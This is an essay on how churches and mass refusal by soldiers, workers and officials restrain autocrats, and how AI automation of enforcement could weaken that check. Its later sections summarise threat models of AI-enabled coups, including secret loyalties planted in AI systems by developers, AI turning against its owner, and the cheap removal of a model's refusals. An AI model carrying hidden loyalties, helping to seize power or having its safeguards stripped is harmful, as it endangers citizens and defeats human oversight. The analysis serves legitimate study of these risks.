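Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns succeeded much more often when part of the security forces defected. But soldiers also tend to abandon a ruler who is already losing, so this difference probably overstates the effect of defections.

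Clergy can encourage defection by telling soldiers that an order is sinful, or by standing in front of them, as nuns did before the tanks in Manila. Words alone often fail. On March 23, 1980, Archbishop Óscar Romero told El Salvador's soldiers in a sermon that they did not have to obey an order against the law of God, and commanded them to stop the repression. A gunman killed him at Mass the next day. The army held together, and the civil war that followed killed about 75,000 people.

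During Iran's revolution, soldiers and workers deserted the ruler at the same time. In 1978 clergy loyal to the exiled Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini organized protests through the mosques. Oil workers went on strike in the autumn, and by the end of December Iran had stopped exporting oil, the government's main source of income. Khomeini also urged soldiers to desert, and many conscripts did. On February 11, 1979, the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell, after which the clerics built their own autocracy.

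Rulers need officials for what they know and to keep government offices running. The computer workers who walked out of the Philippine vote count in 1986 made it much harder for Marcos to present the result as honest. Foreign governments can penalize repression from abroad. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland after its government declared martial law, and lifted the last of them in February 1987, after the government had freed its political prisoners.

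### Why automation might remove this dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people's interests largely because they need people to run them. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army. Autocrats depend less on public approval than elected governments do, but even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, those forces restrain a government in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to its soldiers, or to the part of the population they come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order, individually or as a unit. AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the security apparatus. It could also help a state predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government.

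Rulers would have good reasons to replace people with AI. Unlike human officials, AI systems that stay under control do not take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. Strikes would also be less effective, because employers could replace the strikers with AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares this future with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so need their citizens' taxes less. The comparison is useful, but political scientists disagree about how much oil helps autocrats. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Iran was a rentier state in 1978, and its oil workers had enormous leverage because so much of the budget came from the oil they produced. Income from AI would be safer for a ruler than income from oil only if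 running the data centers and power plants took very few people, or people who would not strike.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried that humans in general, including the powerful, will gradually lose influence without anyone planning it. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, consider a faster and more deliberate danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many others, and some of them may refuse or talk. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

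- A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him.
- The developers of an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which would show itself only after an army had started to use it.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

The first of these matters most for a ruler who is already in office and facing a hostile church. (Applying either argument to churches is an inference.)

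### An illustration with 100,000 enforcers

A hypothetical ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police and needs 60,000 of them to stay in power. Bishops condemn the government, crowds fill the streets, and half of the soldiers and police refuse to act. The ruler has only 50,000 left and loses power.

Now suppose machines have replaced 30,000 of the enforcers. Half of the remaining 70,000 people refuse, which leaves 35,000 people and 30,000 machines. That total of 65,000 is enough for the ruler to survive, even though the bishops were just as persuasive as before.

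| Enforcers replaced by machines | People left | People the ruler still needs | Share who must refuse to bring the ruler down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 60,000 | More than 40% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | More than 50% |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | More than 57% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | More than 80% |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 | Refusal is not enough |

A ruler therefore doesn't have to automate everything. In this example, people's refusal stops mattering when 40% of the force is still human.

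The example also assumes that half of the people refuse in every case, which probably understates the effect of the machines. A soldier deciding whether to disobey considers whether the ruler will survive to punish him. Without machines, a soldier who expects half of his comrades to refuse can expect the ruler to fall. With 30,000 machines, he can expect the ruler to survive, so he and his comrades have more reason to obey.

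### The people who run the machines

Machines need people to operate, charge and repair them. Suppose that 3,000 technicians, in addition to the 70,000 soldiers and police, each keep ten machines running, and that nobody can take over a colleague's machines. If half of the technicians refuse along with half of the soldiers and police, the ruler has 35,000 people and 15,000 machines, for a total of 50,000, the same as with no machines.

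The ruler in this example needs 25,000 working machines to go with the 35,000 loyal soldiers and police. If 501 technicians refuse, he falls.

If automation still depends on technicians, the power to refuse orders passes to a smaller group. This could help a church that had members among them. But a ruler can pick 3,000 technicians for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely, which would be much harder with 100,000 recruits. Conscripts come from the same villages as the crowd and may have the same priest, while technicians chosen for their politics may never hear a bishop's letter read out. A church's broad following among the poor would therefore help it less than a single chaplain whom the technicians trusted.

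The technicians would also lose this leverage if the machines could maintain one another. They would lose it too if a foreign company ran the machines from abroad, but the ruler would then depend on that company and its government.

### How far armies have automated

Ukraine has put more ground robots into combat than any other country for which there are good figures. It is a democracy defending itself against invasion, but an autocrat could buy similar machines. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives Defense Ministry figures for the robots' supply and evacuation missions, which rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the army to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, according to the Milwaukee Independent.

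Most of these robots carry things. In the units that use them most, about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation (Farr 2026, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*). A battalion commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps said robots handled about 80% of the corps's front-line logistics, a figure that doesn't cover the rest of the army (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*).

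Armed robots have had mixed results. One machine, of a type costing $10,000 to $30,000, held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry, but batteries and ammunition run out quickly and operators need a lot of training (Small Wars Journal 2026). Robots also captured a Russian position in the spring. In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without soldiers, against Russian lines near Lyman, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026). The account of that attack comes from Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*).

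"No soldiers" means that no soldiers are alongside the robots. People still choose the targets and usually steer the robots. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that AI on one company's robots helps operators spot enemy soldiers at longer range. One Ukrainian robot drove almost 20 kilometers with nobody steering, but troops had first scanned the route with a laser, and a crew watched for mines and drones (Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

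RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why robots are still poor infantry. Moving through a battlefield takes a lot of computing. A robot that carries its own computers is expensive and complicated, while one that relies on remote computers needs a radio link, which an enemy can attack.

These limits would matter less in a capital city, because a government can map its own streets in advance and protesters rarely have jamming equipment or attack drones. But police work requires more restraint than war. A machine that shoots people is easier to build than one that can pull a single person out of a crowd without hurting anyone. A ruler who only had machines that shoot could threaten a massacre but would find it hard to clear a square quietly. The threat may be enough, since a Ukrainian minister has claimed that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered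 to unmanned systems in one winter.

### Police and industry

Police forces have automated much less than armies, except in surveillance. The Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026 but leaves enforcement to human officers, according to Popa's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). The model described in Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) moves on wheels, has no gun, and politely warns e-bike riders who aren't wearing helmets. Singapore wants humanoid robots to help with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

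More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics (Bloomberg, *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments*, 2025). Patrol robots have been less successful. Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to the summary in Slashdot's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short-Circuiting*. One robot ran over a toddler's foot and another fell into a fountain, according to 404 Media's report of the same name.

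None of these machines could replace a riot policeman. A traffic robot could free an officer to face a crowd, but that officer can still refuse to hit anyone. In the terms of the example, machines have replaced almost no enforcers as of late 2026, and a ruler facing crowds like those of 1986 or 1989 would still need people to disperse them.

Automation varies much more in industry. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers worldwide in 2023, and 1,012 in South Korea, the most automated country. In Western Australia, mining companies run driverless trucks from control rooms in Perth, more than a thousand kilometers away. But many strikes still disrupt business. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. A few months later they also won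 limits on automation, which is the change most likely to weaken their next strike.

Desk work needs no robots, so officials may be the first group a ruler can largely do without. A program could already add up election returns with very few people in the room, and fewer people would then be able to walk out and tell a bishop what they had seen. (This is an inference.)

### Could the machines refuse?

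Developers could try to build AI that refuses some orders. The AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it argues that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Davidson and his colleagues want governments to buy AI for important systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one person can corrupt all of it.

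An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would be little help to a church under a dictator who writes the laws. Poland's 1953 decree on church posts was law, and so are the decrees that have closed Nicaragua's religious organizations. A system that refused to shoot unarmed people regardless of the law would be more useful, but a ruler would avoid it if he had another choice. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could remove most refusals from a model with public weights for less than $200, so a ruler who could not buy an obedient system might be able to make one.

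*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that authoritarian states will not be able to keep autonomous AI loyal. A government can threaten a disloyal officer with prison, but it has no comparable threat to use against an AI agent, which might break the law or act against the regime. This is a problem for rulers, since nobody yet has a reliable way to make capable AI do what its owner wants. But an AI system that turned on a dictator would not necessarily do so to help protesters or anyone else.

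One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in a comment that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. That risk could still lead a cautious ruler to keep more human soldiers than he needed. To control the AI, he would need officers who could stop the machines, and those officers could also stop them at a bishop's request.

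### Rulers who still want approval

Force is only one way autocrats stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI supports authoritarian practices, reviews research that puts co-optation and legitimation (efforts to make people think well of the regime) alongside repression. Autocrats often manipulate information because it costs less than violence. A ruler with robot police might therefore still want a cardinal at his inauguration and pay for the clergy's support.

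But if rulers have this preference mainly because repression is expensive, cheaper repression would weaken it. Still, some rulers want to be loved or believe God will judge them, and automation would not change that. A church's influence would then depend on the ruler's character, whereas in Manila the church influenced officers who had promised Marcos their loyalty.

### Which routes would last

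All four routes are open in late 2026, because rulers still need human police, most industries still need workers, and governments still trade. If automation continued, the routes would probably close at different speeds. Officials look the easiest to replace. Strikes would lose their power one industry at a time, and would stay effective longest where a few skilled people keep something essential running. Appeals to soldiers and police would work until robots could control a crowd, and might then quickly stop working, because the necessary share of refusals rises steeply, as the table shows.

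In countries that import their chips, robots or AI models, foreign pressure would probably remain effective after strikes no longer worked. A worldwide church could lobby the supplying country's government to halt spare parts and updates.

Religious institutions can still persuade the people who give orders, however few soldiers and workers those people need. Marcos refused on live television to let General Ver attack, and Erich Honecker hesitated to jail the activists whom the Stasi had identified. Automation could make such decisions more important, because there would be no officers to stall an order, as one colonel did by claiming that he was still looking for his maps.

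But persuasion has seldom worked alone. In February 1990 a Catholic bishop, Isidore de Souza, chaired a national conference in Benin that stripped the country's military ruler, Mathieu Kérékou, of most of his powers. Kérékou accepted the decision and left office after losing an election the next year. De Souza's skill and standing helped, but Kérékou's government had also run out of money, and teachers and civil servants had been striking over unpaid wages. A ruler with an income from AI and machines to do the strikers' work could have rejected the conference's decision and stayed in power.
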